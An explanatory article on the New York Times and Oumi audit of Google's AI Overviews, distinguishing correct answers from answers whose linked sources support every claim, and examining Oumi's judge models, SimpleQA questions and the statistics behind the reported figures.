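# Correct answers without supporting sources in Google's AI Overviews: the New York Times and Oumi analysis

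## AI Overviews and the difference between a correct and a supported answer

In April 2026, The New York Times reported that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results, correctly answered about 91% of a set of factual test questions. More than half of those correct answers contained at least one claim that the linked web pages did not fully support.

The AI start-up Oumi ran the test at the request of the New York Times. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's syndicated copy of the article, calls correct answers "ungrounded" when a reader who follows the links cannot confirm everything in the summary.

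Google began putting these summaries at the top of its results page in 2024, and by July 2025 it counted more than two billion users. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over forty days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared on 13.7% of all the searches and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Users cannot switch the feature off, but they can filter the results down to plain web links after each search, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

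### From search to summary

A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, writes the overviews, using search results as well as what it learned in training. Google described the process in November 2026 in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, and *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) set out the main steps for people who run websites.

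An AI Overview starts with an ordinary search. Google's ranking system returns a list of pages, the pages are checked for relevance, and the model receives snippets from them. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for example, Google's guide for site owners says the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The model then writes its summary from the search results. Google calls this "grounding", and researchers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation. Next, the model cites pages that support the information in the response, a step Google calls "corroboration". Finally, Google's systems choose which of these links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

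The links on the screen are therefore a selection, and they need not match the results underneath. Danny Sullivan, speaking as Google's Search Liaison at an event covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Central Live NYC*, explained that the links in an overview come from a broader set of searches than the one the user typed. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in the overviews they collected were missing from the first page of results for the same search.

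Many of the links lead to a particular passage on a page. Their addresses contain words from the passage, known as a text fragment, which the browser uses to jump to it. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, an account of the audit from inside the company, Webb (2026) describes this as the most common kind of link in an overview.

The published figures describe AI Overviews as they stood last winter, before Google made further changes. Oumi ran its test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, shortly after Google's *Just ask anything* announced Gemini 3 as the default model for overviews worldwide. Google has since started placing more links next to the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. Southern's (2026) *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The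 Default Model In AI Mode* reports that Google moved the hardest overview questions to that newer model in November 2026.

### What Google says about the links

Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that overviews come with links to web content "that supports the information presented in the overview", and that people can use these links to dig deeper into a topic. On its help page, Google warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises readers to click through to the supporting pages and check anything important in more than one place.

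Google's claim that its overviews invent less than other AI systems dates from May 2024. Within weeks of the American launch, people were sharing overviews that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, or that treated a joke about eating rocks as advice. Google responded in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that the feature does more than generate text from training data. It summarizes the results of a search, and Google wrote that it was built to show only information backed up by top web results. Overviews therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate' or make things up" in the way other products might. Google attributed most errors to misread queries, misread nuances of language on web pages, or a shortage of good material. The 2025 document repeats the claim in nearly the same words.

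Taken literally, this is a promise about sourcing and only indirectly about truth. Google's own example shows the difference. Hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks a person should eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject. The overview's answer was absurd even though it linked to that piece as a source.

### Correct, supported and faithful

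An overview is *correct* if it gives the right answer to the question. The rest of its text doesn't count. Webb points out that this applies to Oumi's figures, because the testers had a reference answer for each question but no reference for anything else in the overview.

A claim is a single factual statement, and it is *supported* if a reader could establish it from the cited text alone. Under Oumi's rule, an overview is *fully supported*, or grounded, only if every claim in it is supported, so a correct answer with one unsupported claim is ungrounded.

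An answer is correct if the claim that addresses the question is right, but it is fully supported only if the linked sources back every claim in it. In an invented example, a user asks what year the Aldmere lighthouse opened, and the overview correctly answers 1871 but adds that the lighthouse stands 31 metres tall. The linked page gives the year but not the height, so this is an ungrounded correct answer, whether or not the height is right.

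For an answer that consists of a single claim, the possibilities come down to four:

| The overview's answer | The linked page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1871." | A history of the lighthouse with the date 1871 | Correct and supported |
| "It opened in 1871." | A photo gallery with no dates | Correct but unsupported |
| "It opened in 1817." | A travel blog with the misprint 1817 | Wrong but supported |
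| "It opened in 1817." | A photo gallery with no dates | Wrong and unsupported |

Someone who clicks through to the photo gallery cannot tell from it which of the two dates is right. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, told The New York Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" The travel blog is worse because clicking through to it appears to confirm a mistake.

Real answers fit the grid less neatly. One overview in the audit said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him as an inductee. A careful reader could catch that error by following the link. Another overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica to 1987, a year late. According to the Miami Herald text, it linked to a Facebook post with no date, a travel blog with an inexact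 date, and a Wikipedia page that contained both 1986 and 1987. Whether the Wikipedia page supports the wrong answer depends on which line the reader sees. Xu and colleagues use a separate label, "ambiguous", for claims on which the cited material conflicts, and they count such claims as inconsistent with the sources.

Support also doesn't show where the model got the claim. A citation is *faithful* if the model drew on the cited page when it wrote the sentence. Suppose Gemini wrote the year 1871 from its training data and only afterwards attached a page that happens to contain the same year. The claim would be supported, but the citation would not be faithful. An outsider can test support by reading the page, but testing faithfulness requires knowing what went into the model. Webb concedes that Oumi could not know this, and that Gemini may have used other parts of the cited pages or sources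 that never appeared on the screen.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the public argument about these figures depends on which of two meanings people give the word "hallucination". In everyday use, a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Google uses the word this way when it writes that the model in AI Mode, its more conversational search feature, may "confidently present information that is inaccurate". Its advice to people who publish AI-written text also equates hallucinations with inaccuracies, as reported in MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026).

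Oumi uses the word differently. For Webb, a hallucination is a claim that the information in the model's input does not support, whether or not the claim is true. The two usages differ on the middle rows of the table. The correct date cited to the photo gallery is a hallucination in Oumi's sense but not in the everyday sense. The misprint copied from the travel blog is false, so it can count as a hallucination in the everyday sense, but Oumi's checker would not flag it.

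So if some share of an overview's claims are described as "hallucinated", the same share are not necessarily false, and "false" and "unsupported" are safer words. Google has not used "hallucinate" consistently either. In 2024 it said that overviews generally don't hallucinate because they are backed by web results. That statement uses the source-based sense, so Oumi's finding bears directly on it.

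### A standard for support, and three hard cases

The definition of support comes partly from Google's own researchers. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard called "attributable to identified sources". When a system supplies a set of passages *P* along with a statement *s*, the statement, read at a particular time, is attributable to *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

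A statement has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. "He was 25 years old" needs context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the annotator should judge that longer version. The time also matters, because whether "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on the year. Rashkin and colleagues trained annotators to ask first whether they could understand the statement and then whether the source supported it, and found moderate to high agreement between them.

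By design, the standard does not measure whether a statement is true. A statement can be attributable to a bad source, and Rashkin and colleagues treat source quality as a separate thing to measure. The four rows of the table come from the same separation of truth from attribution. Applying the standard still requires judgement, as three kinds of claim show.

Some claims do not appear on the page but follow from it. If a passage says that Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album was released in November 1968, a reader can work out his age at the release, and Rashkin and colleagues accept that age as attributable. They are warier of the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes when the source gives only the running times of three named films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To reach that total, a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and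 assume that all the times refer to the theatrical versions.

Auditors have to decide whether a claim counts as supported when it can only be inferred from the source. Xu and colleagues label such claims "vague" and count them as consistent with the source. In one of their examples, an overview gave the end time of the 2026 Oscars ceremony as around 10:30 p.m., but the cited pages gave only the previous year's finishing time and a typical length for the show. That seems a fair guess, though a stricter grader could reasonably reject it. HallOumi++, the unreleased AI model that Oumi used to check support, also has a label for these claims, "inferred", but Webb does not explain whether the published totals count them as supported.

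Common knowledge raises a different problem. The Aldmere overview might add that lighthouses help ships to navigate, when the linked page never mentions this. The sentence "According to this page, lighthouses help ships to navigate" is false, so on a strict reading the claim fails, yet no sensible reader would want a citation for it. The standard allows for background knowledge because all reading relies on it, for example to understand that "his debut album" refers to the musician named a line earlier. But the lighthouse claim consists entirely of common knowledge, rather than using it to interpret the page. What counts as background knowledge also varies from person to person, as Rashkin and colleagues note. HallOumi++ has a label for common knowledge, which suggests that Oumi saw the problem. The headline figure is less worrying if many of the unsupported claims are trivial in this way.

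The last difficulty is the size of *P*. Suppose the link jumps to a sentence about the lighthouse's red and white paint, and the opening date is three paragraphs further down. Rashkin and colleagues let *P* be a paragraph or even a single sentence, so their definition does not settle whether the date has support. The date is supported if *P* is the whole page, but not if *P* is only the linked passage. The choice depends on what a link to a passage is supposed to do, since a user in a hurry may read only the sentence the browser lands on, while a patient one will scroll. Oumi checked claims against the text fragments. Xu and colleagues checked theirs against the full text of the page and treated the fragment only as a hint about where to look. On the Aldmere page, Oumi's method would mark the date as unsupported and Xu and colleagues' method would mark it as supported, and neither result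 would be a mistake.

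## How Oumi checked whether the cited sources support an answer

Oumi automated most of the audit. Its software entered questions into Google Search, recorded each overview and the passages it linked to, and sent the text to two judge models (AI models that grade another AI system's output). One judge compared the overview's answer with a reference answer, and the other compared every claim in the overview with the linked passages. A person then checked a small sample of the verdicts. Oumi ran this procedure twice, in October 2025 and February 2026.

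### The questions

The questions came from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and which American TV station the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on (KVOS-TV). About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people.

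Human annotators wrote the questions, and each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are good answers. The annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. The annotator also supplied a link to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two annotators disagreed or if their sources all came from one website.

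This helps in an audit of citations because it means pages with the answer existed when OpenAI compiled the test. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Some pages will have changed or disappeared since, but a shortage of suitable pages is unlikely to be the usual reason an overview gives the right answer without a supporting link.

OpenAI also chose the questions to be hard for language models. The annotator checked answers from four OpenAI models and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the final set correctly. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty. Google objects that the set does not reflect what people actually search for. Maarten Sap, who teaches natural language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called that objection "somewhat valid" in an interview for *Why Google AI Overviews expose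 AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026). But ordinary searches seldom have an agreed answer, which Oumi needed to grade thousands of overviews automatically.

### From search page to text

For each question, the software ran an ordinary Google search. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. When one appeared, the software expanded it, took a screenshot and recorded the addresses of the linked pages. A text-recognition model then converted the screenshot to text, which Webb calls the most robust way of extracting it. If that model misread a digit in a date, both judges would have received the wrong date as part of Google's answer.

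Sap told Ortiz that testing through the normal search page was a good method and "the only option we have", because products like this rarely offer outside researchers a more controlled connection. But Google may write a new overview for every search. According to the Miami Herald text, the same query can produce a right answer and, seconds later, a wrong one. Each overview in the audit is therefore one sample of what Google might have shown. And because the software kept retrying, the audit cannot show how often a single search would produce an overview.

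The software then downloaded the linked pages and looked for the exact passage, or text fragment, that each link pointed to. Oumi kept an overview only if every link pointed to a passage and the software could find it. A single link to a PDF or a whole web page was enough to exclude an overview. Webb explains that Oumi wanted to be sure the text it gave the judge was the text Google presented as its source.

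The February analysis included 1,609 of the 4,326 questions. Webb does not say how many of the others were dropped because of this rule and how many because the overview was missing or pages would not load.

The rule could have biased the results in either direction. An overview with ten links had more chances to be excluded than one with two, so the overviews that remained may be shorter and simpler than usual, with fewer claims that could be wrong. They may also be better sourced than usual, since a link to a passage suggests that Google's system had found particular words to match the claim. The rule also removed cases in which a website had deleted or reworded the passage after Google copied it. But a link to a whole page lets the reader look for support anywhere on it, so some of the excluded overviews might have passed easily. Webb reports no test of the overviews that Oumi excluded.

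### Grading the answer

The first judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, received the overview and the reference answer and assessed whether the overview was correct. Webb later writes "GPT-4" when describing how the judges were checked, and doesn't explain the difference. Ortiz's article suggests that HallOumi, Oumi's own model, assessed accuracy, but by Webb's account it assessed only whether the cited sources supported the overview.

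Webb does not reproduce the instructions that Oumi gave to GPT-5, but Wei and colleagues published the ones OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, which show how this kind of grading works. One example asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. The response "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" counts as incorrect. A response that names Malia and Sasha and adds their birth dates counts as correct, because it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. The reference answer has no birth dates, so the grader has nothing to check them against.

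OpenAI's instructions include a third grade, "not attempted", for a response that neither gives the answer nor contradicts it. Oumi's published totals include only correct and incorrect overviews. Webb does not explain how Oumi treated overviews that discussed the topic without answering the question.

### What HallOumi takes in and puts out

The second judge, HallOumi++, is an unreleased successor to HallOumi, which Oumi made public in April 2025. HallOumi is the best available evidence of how HallOumi++ works, although Oumi may have changed more than it has described.

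HallOumi needs three pieces of text: the source material (the "context"), the question someone put to an AI system (the "request"), and the text to check (the "response"). Oumi instructs users to split the context and the response into sentences before running the model. For each sentence of the response, HallOumi then produces a verdict of supported or unsupported, a confidence score, a list of the relevant sentences in the context, and a short explanation. Oumi (2025) suggests that users set their own threshold for the score, depending on whether they would rather miss some unsupported claims or raise some false alarms. A lighter version gives only the verdict and the score.

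Oumi's founders demonstrated HallOumi in an interview for AIwire's *Oumi Takes Aim at LLM Hallucinations, One Sentence at a Time* (2025). In one example, a language model's answer about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, included the claim that the law covers only businesses and excludes nonprofits. HallOumi marked the sentence as unsupported with 98% confidence and pointed to line 32 of the source, according to which the law also covers nonprofits and government agencies.

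In the other example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used a short Wikipedia excerpt to answer whether President Xi Jinping's response to COVID-19 was effective. One sentence of its answer credited China with "significant contributions to global epidemic prevention and control". The excerpt mentioned no such contributions, and HallOumi also marked that sentence as unsupported.

HallOumi's verdict is the same in both examples, although the source contradicts the first claim and doesn't mention the second. Only the contradiction is a reason to think the AI Overview is wrong.

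Oumi also designed the model to be strict and "to not make any assumptions". According to AIwire, it does not count a claim as supported just because the claim is "generally true" or "likely". On its demonstration page, Oumi asks users for claims based on information "solely in the context document". Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, told AIwire that demand for this strictness came from companies in regulated industries such as finance and health care, which need to know whether a summary goes beyond its source documents. Someone looking up the year a museum opened would probably accept a looser standard.

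A sentence can contain several facts, and a strict checker has to test all of them. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on building small fact-checking models, gives the example of a sentence reporting that some airlines say they cannot control the weather or labour problems, and that experts disagree. The sentence makes four assertions, two about the airlines and two about the experts. In the source, the expert accepts that airlines cannot control the weather and disagrees only about labour, so one of the four assertions is unsupported, and so is the whole sentence. Oumi describes HallOumi as breaking claims into "subclaims" in a similar way, but HallOumi's verdict applies to the whole sentence. Webb uses "sentence" and "claim" almost interchangeably, so the claims in Oumi's totals may be whole sentences, some with more than one fact.

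### How Oumi trained the public version

Oumi built HallOumi by further training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta, on examples that each contain a source text, a claim and the right verdict. Oumi's description of HallOumi lists four sets of training data, two of which Oumi generated itself. Oumi also names a much larger Llama model as a source of the training data and warns that HallOumi may have picked up that model's biases.

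The third set is a selection from ANLI, an older collection of short passages paired with statements. Each pair is labeled according to whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither.

The fourth set comes from the *MiniCheck* project, whose researchers produced examples in two ways. One starts from a claim, such as that the Aldmere lighthouse, the invented example from the previous section, opened in 1871. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the claim only when combined, such as "The lighthouse opened in the same year as the harbour wall" and "The harbour wall opened in 1871". It then writes a short document containing the information in both, and the claim and this document form a supported example. Next it rewrites the document without the second sentence. If a further check confirms that the opening year no longer follows, the claim and the shorter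 document form an unsupported example.

The other way starts from a human-written document. GPT-4 summarises part of it in one sentence. The researchers delete the sentences of that part one at a time, and after each deletion they test which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text.

Examples like these train a model to detect when a claim lacks support because one sentence is missing. They also make its verdicts depend on how much of the source it receives. If HallOumi++ learned from similar examples, it should label a claim unsupported whenever the necessary sentence is outside the text it receives, even if that sentence is only a few lines further down the page.

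### The finer labels of HallOumi++

HallOumi++ uses more verdicts than its predecessor. Webb lists "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge", "lie" "and so on", but does not define them. Suppose a linked passage reads "The Aldmere lighthouse opened in 1871, when its designer was 28." Going by the ordinary meanings of the words, the claim that the designer was born in about 1843 would be inferred, calling the lighthouse "much-loved" would be an embellishment, and saying that lighthouses help ships to navigate would be common knowledge. "Lie" presumably covers claims that the source contradicts, such as an opening date of 1817.

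With these labels, Oumi could have reported how many of the unsupported claims were serious. Its published totals have only two categories, supported and unsupported, and no public account explains how the finer labels fit into them. Neither the New York Times article nor Ortiz explains it, and Oumi's technical material describes only the first HallOumi, which never had the extra labels.

Other researchers have handled this in different ways. When the *MiniCheck* researchers used ANLI to train their own models, they counted statements that a passage neither implies nor contradicts as unsupported. *Factored Verification* (2023), a paper on checking summaries of academic work, is strict about inferences. If a summary infers that a public transport policy was meant to address sustainability, the claim counts as hallucinated unless the source explicitly states that aim. Xu and colleagues, as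 described earlier, count a claim as consistent with the source even if a reader can only infer it.

Because the first HallOumi was designed to be strict, Oumi probably counted embellishments as unsupported. It may or may not have done the same with inferences and common knowledge. Oumi may therefore have classed some answers as ungrounded only because they included a sensible inference or a commonly known fact, and no one outside the company can tell how many. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) object more generally to treating groundedness as a yes-or-no property.

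### Why one unsupported claim is enough

A correct overview needs only one right answer, while a fully supported one needs backing for every claim it makes, which becomes harder as overviews get longer. If each claim has a probability *p* of being supported, and the claims are independent of one another, then the probability that all *n* claims in an overview are supported is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*

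*Factored Verification* scores a summary in the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of its claims. If 90% of claims are supported, an overview with one claim passes 90% of the time, one with three claims 73%, and one with ten claims 35%. The overviews in Oumi's February round averaged about three claims each.

In practice, the claims in an overview are not independent. An overview with badly chosen links is likely to have several unsupported claims, so the failures are concentrated in fewer overviews, and more overviews pass than the formula predicts. Longer overviews are still more likely to fail, however. If Google's model added a sentence of background to every overview, more of its correct answers would be ungrounded, even if its links were as good as before.

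There is still a case for the rule, because readers don't know in advance which claim lacks support, and an overview uses the same confident wording for background details as for its main answer. But someone who wants only the year a lighthouse opened loses little if the sentence about its height has no source. That reader would benefit more from knowing how often the linked passages support the claim that answers the question, and Oumi's published totals do not separate that claim from the rest.

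### One overview, two judges

Suppose the question is "In what year did the Aldmere lighthouse open?" and the reference answer is 1871. Google's overview reads: "The Aldmere lighthouse opened in 1871. Hester Vane designed it. Its last keeper left in 1984."

The overview has two links. The first opens a page titled "History of the Aldmere lighthouse" at the sentence "It opened on 3 May 1871." The second opens "Hester Vane, engineer" at the sentence "She designed the lighthouse at Aldmere."

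GPT-5 compares the overview with the reference answer and marks the overview as correct because both contain 1871. The details about the designer and the keeper do not affect this verdict.

HallOumi++ receives the three claims and the two linked passages, together with the title and address of each page. Without the titles, it would be unclear what "It" and "She" refer to. The first passage supports the opening date and the second supports the designer. Neither mentions a keeper, so the third claim is unsupported and the overview counts as an ungrounded correct answer.

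Now suppose the judge receives both pages in full. The history page has this sentence six paragraphs below the opening date: "The last keeper left in 1984, when an automatic lamp took over." All three claims now have support, so the same overview is fully supported.

| Claim | Linked passages only | Whole pages |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871 | Supported | Supported |
| Hester Vane designed it | Supported | Supported |
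| Its last keeper left in 1984 | Unsupported | Supported |
| **The overview as a whole** | **Ungrounded** | **Fully supported** |

A judge who reads more of the page can also find evidence against an overview. If a note at the bottom of the history page gave the opening year as 1872, a judge with only the linked passage would mark 1871 as supported, while a judge with the whole page would find a conflict. The Wikipedia page on the Bob Marley Museum has such a conflict, since it gives two founding years. Still, the rest of a page is usually much more likely to support a claim than to contradict it, so the passage-only rule probably raised Oumi's count of unsupported claims.

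Oumi's method seems to have been lenient in another respect. Webb describes the context as the combined passages, titles and addresses of all the cited sources. If the judge received them in that form, a claim would pass if any cited passage supported it, even if Google had attached the link for that passage to a different sentence. In the lighthouse example, the designer's name would count as supported even if the link to the page about Vane stood next to the sentence about the keeper. A reader who clicked the link nearest the designer's name would not find the name on that page.

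Oumi used passages, titles and addresses because it assumed that Gemini had received the same material, but only Google knows what Gemini was given. Webb's definition of a hallucination depends on the model's input, so the 1984 date would be a hallucination if Gemini had received only the two linked passages, but not if it had received the sentence about the last keeper. Oumi's judge would have marked the date as a hallucination either way. The linked passages leave out the date, so a reader who wants to confirm it has to search the rest of the page.

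## What the audit counted and found

The New York Times reported Oumi's finding that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, and that 37% of those correct overviews were ungrounded. In February 2026, 91% were correct, and 56% of the correct ones were ungrounded. On these figures, Google's answers became more accurate but harder to confirm through the links.

The Miami Herald text reports 4,326 searches in each round, one for each SimpleQA question. The percentages are based only on the overviews that Oumi could grade, of which there were 1,609 in February. Neither Webb nor the New York Times gives the number for October.

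### The February count

Webb's post includes diagrams with the February counts, and the remaining figures in this table follow from them by arithmetic.

| February 2026 | Overviews | Share of all 1,609 | Share of the 1,472 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% | 43% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% | 57% |
| Wrong | 137 | 9% | |

Several percentages for the same result have circulated because people divide by different totals. Webb counts all overviews, including wrong ones, and reports that 39% were "trustworthy", which Webb defines as both correct and fully supported. The New York Times looked only at the correct overviews and reported that 56% of them were ungrounded. Webb's counts give 57%, a negligible difference that neither account explains. The title of Webb's post describes 50% of overviews as untrustworthy, which fits neither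 calculation well, since 61% failed Webb's own definition.

A different set of similar questions would have given slightly different results. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error of a share *p* among *n* cases,

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and a margin of about two standard errors either way covers most of the variation that chance produces. For the 57% of correct overviews that were ungrounded, the margin is about 2.5 points. For the 91% that were correct, it is about 1.4 points. Chance in the choice of questions therefore does not threaten the finding that more than half of the correct overviews had an unsupported claim. The margins don't allow for mistakes by the judge models, or for any difference between the overviews Oumi graded and those it left out.

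Google objected that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. Webb reports that Google prefers Verified-SimpleQA, its own version with fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the questions, and that each Gemini model's scores on the two tests differ by no more than about three points. Those scores are for the models without AI Overviews, but they suggest that errors in the reference answers would change the 91% by only a few points.

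Press coverage also quoted a Google test in which Gemini 3, working on its own, gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google told the New York Times that AI Overviews are more accurate because the model gets search results first, and Oumi's 9% error rate is consistent with that.

### From claims to answers

The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the linked passages supported 67% of them. Webb also splits the claims by whether the overview was correct. Of all the claims, 63% were supported claims in correct overviews and 29% were unsupported claims in correct overviews. Supported and unsupported claims in wrong overviews each made up another 4%.

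The sources supported 63 of every 92 claims (about 68.5%) in correct overviews and about half in wrong ones. The supported claims in a wrong overview may be true. For example, an overview can give the wrong year for a museum's opening but correctly name the museum's city and cite a good source for it.

If the sources supported 68.5% of the claims in correct overviews, it may seem odd that only 43% of those overviews were fully supported. Under Oumi's rule, though, one unsupported claim is enough to fail an overview. With three independent claims in each, the share of fully supported overviews would be

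0.685 × 0.685 × 0.685 ≈ 0.32

or 32%. The actual share was 11 points higher.

One likely reason is that unsupported claims cluster in overviews with badly chosen links. If every overview made exactly three claims and the same 68.5% of claims were supported, the share of fully supported overviews could range from about 5%, if each ungrounded overview had one unsupported claim, to 68.5%, if each had three.

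Differences in length could also explain the gap. Suppose half the overviews had one claim and the other half had five, which still averages three. The short ones would be fully supported 68.5% of the time and the long ones 15%, for an overall share of about 42%, even without clustering. Oumi has published the total number of claims but not how many each overview had, so outsiders cannot tell the two explanations apart.

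The 842 correct but ungrounded overviews contained about 1,400 unsupported claims, an average of about 1.7 each.

Researchers who study citations often report support for both individual statements and whole responses. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) calls these "statement-level" and "response-level" support, and a response passes only if each of its statements is supported by at least one of its sources. Other systems also show a gap between the two levels. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2025) found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven language models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Oumi's figure of 33% of claims is close to that, although the two studies used different questions and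 checking methods.

### Did support really get worse?

According to the New York Times, the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56% between October and February. Without the October counts, nobody outside Oumi and the newspaper can check the 37% figure. Webb publishes a direct comparison of the two rounds, limited to the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews both times.

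| The same 158 questions | October (Gemini 2) | February (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| *Ungrounded share of the correct overviews* | *42%* | *60%* |

The figures 37% and 56% also appear here, but as shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. The New York Times describes its 37% and 56% as shares of the correct overviews, which would be about 42% and 60% here. The published accounts do not explain why the two pairs of numbers match. The rise is similar either way, at 19 points for all overviews and 18 for the correct ones.

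Because the sample of 158 is small, each share has a sampling error of about 8 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be from 29% to 45% for the 37% share and from 48% to 64% for the 56% share, and these ranges do not overlap.

Because both rounds used the same questions, a sharper test is available. McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after comparisons, ignores every question whose result stayed the same. Let *b* be the number of questions that had an ungrounded correct overview only in February, and *c* the number that had one only in October. If support had not really changed, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test calculates

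*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and chance alone takes *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time.

Webb's percentages are enough to calculate the numerator. Thirty-seven per cent of 158 is about 58 overviews and 56% is about 88, so *b* − *c* is about 30. The denominator depends on how many questions changed in total, which Oumi has not published. The more questions changed in both directions, the more easily chance could explain a net change of 30.

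But there is a limit to how many could have moved. At worst, none of the 58 questions with an ungrounded correct overview in October had one in February, and the 88 in February were all new. That would make 146 changes, and

*z* = 30 / √146 ≈ 2.5

which chance would produce only a little more than 1% of the time. So the rise passes the test even under the least favourable assumption.

The real *z* is probably higher, because a question that was hard to source in October is likely to be hard to source in February. If the results in the two rounds were independent, about 81 questions would have changed and *z* would be about 3.3. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes comparisons on a shared set more precise. One example in the paper is a coding test of 164 questions, almost the same size as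 Oumi's comparison. Two typical models that each solve around half of the problems must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual 5% threshold if the analyst ignores the pairing, and by about 8 points if the analyst uses it. Oumi found a difference of 19 points, which is larger than both.

Wang also separates random variation in the choice of questions from random variation in the answers, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Oumi recorded one overview per question in each round, so both kinds of variation affect its results. McNemar's test accounts for both, but collecting several overviews per question would have given a more precise estimate.

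Google's improved accuracy accounts for about 8 of the net increase of about 30 in correct but ungrounded overviews. Some overviews that were wrong in October were correct in February, and those with an unsupported claim were added to the ungrounded group. The other 22 come from a fall in fully supported correct overviews, from 82 to 60. That fall is less certain, because its *z* is about 1.8 under the least favourable pairing, just short of the usual significance threshold, though such an extreme pairing is unlikely.

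The test also can't identify the cause. Webb attributes the change to the new model and notes that others have seen more hallucination in models trained to reason at length. Google may also have changed how it chose links or how much the overviews said. Length matters because Oumi's rule requires sources to support every claim in an overview. Suppose each claim had a 75% chance of being supported in both rounds, independently of the others. Overviews with two claims would then be fully supported 56% of the time, and those with three claims 42% of the time. The actual shares among correct overviews were 58% in October and 40% in February. One extra claim per overview could therefore have produced most of the change, even if no claim became less likely to have a source. Webb does not give the number of claims for October.

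The October percentages should also be treated with caution because they probably come from a much smaller sample than the February ones. Oumi had 1,609 usable overviews in February, but only 158 of those questions also had one in October. If having a usable overview in one round was unrelated to having one in the other, the October total would be only about 425, though this is a rough estimate.

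### The published examples

Most of the examples in press coverage are wrong answers, so they do not belong to the 56%.

The overview that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 was both wrong and badly sourced. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. The overview's links included a Facebook post in which Marley's daughter Cedella shared photos of a visit.

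The Yo-Yo Ma overview was also wrong, although Google had found the right website. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar failure. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

The exception is the example of Dick Drago, a former baseball pitcher. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, the overview gave his age at death correctly but got the date wrong. The question probably asked for his age, in which case the answer was correct but included a wrong detail. Search Engine Land does not describe the linked pages, so it is unclear whether the answer was also ungrounded. If a linked page gave the same wrong date, it would have supported the claim.

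Oumi graded only the answer to each question, so the 9% error rate can miss other false statements in an overview, as the Drago case shows. TechSpot reported that about one in ten overviews "contains false information", but Oumi did not measure that share, which could be higher.

The New York Times article also includes two cases from outside the audit. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google responded with an overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about it. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google put him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited the win, a false claim that the source supported.

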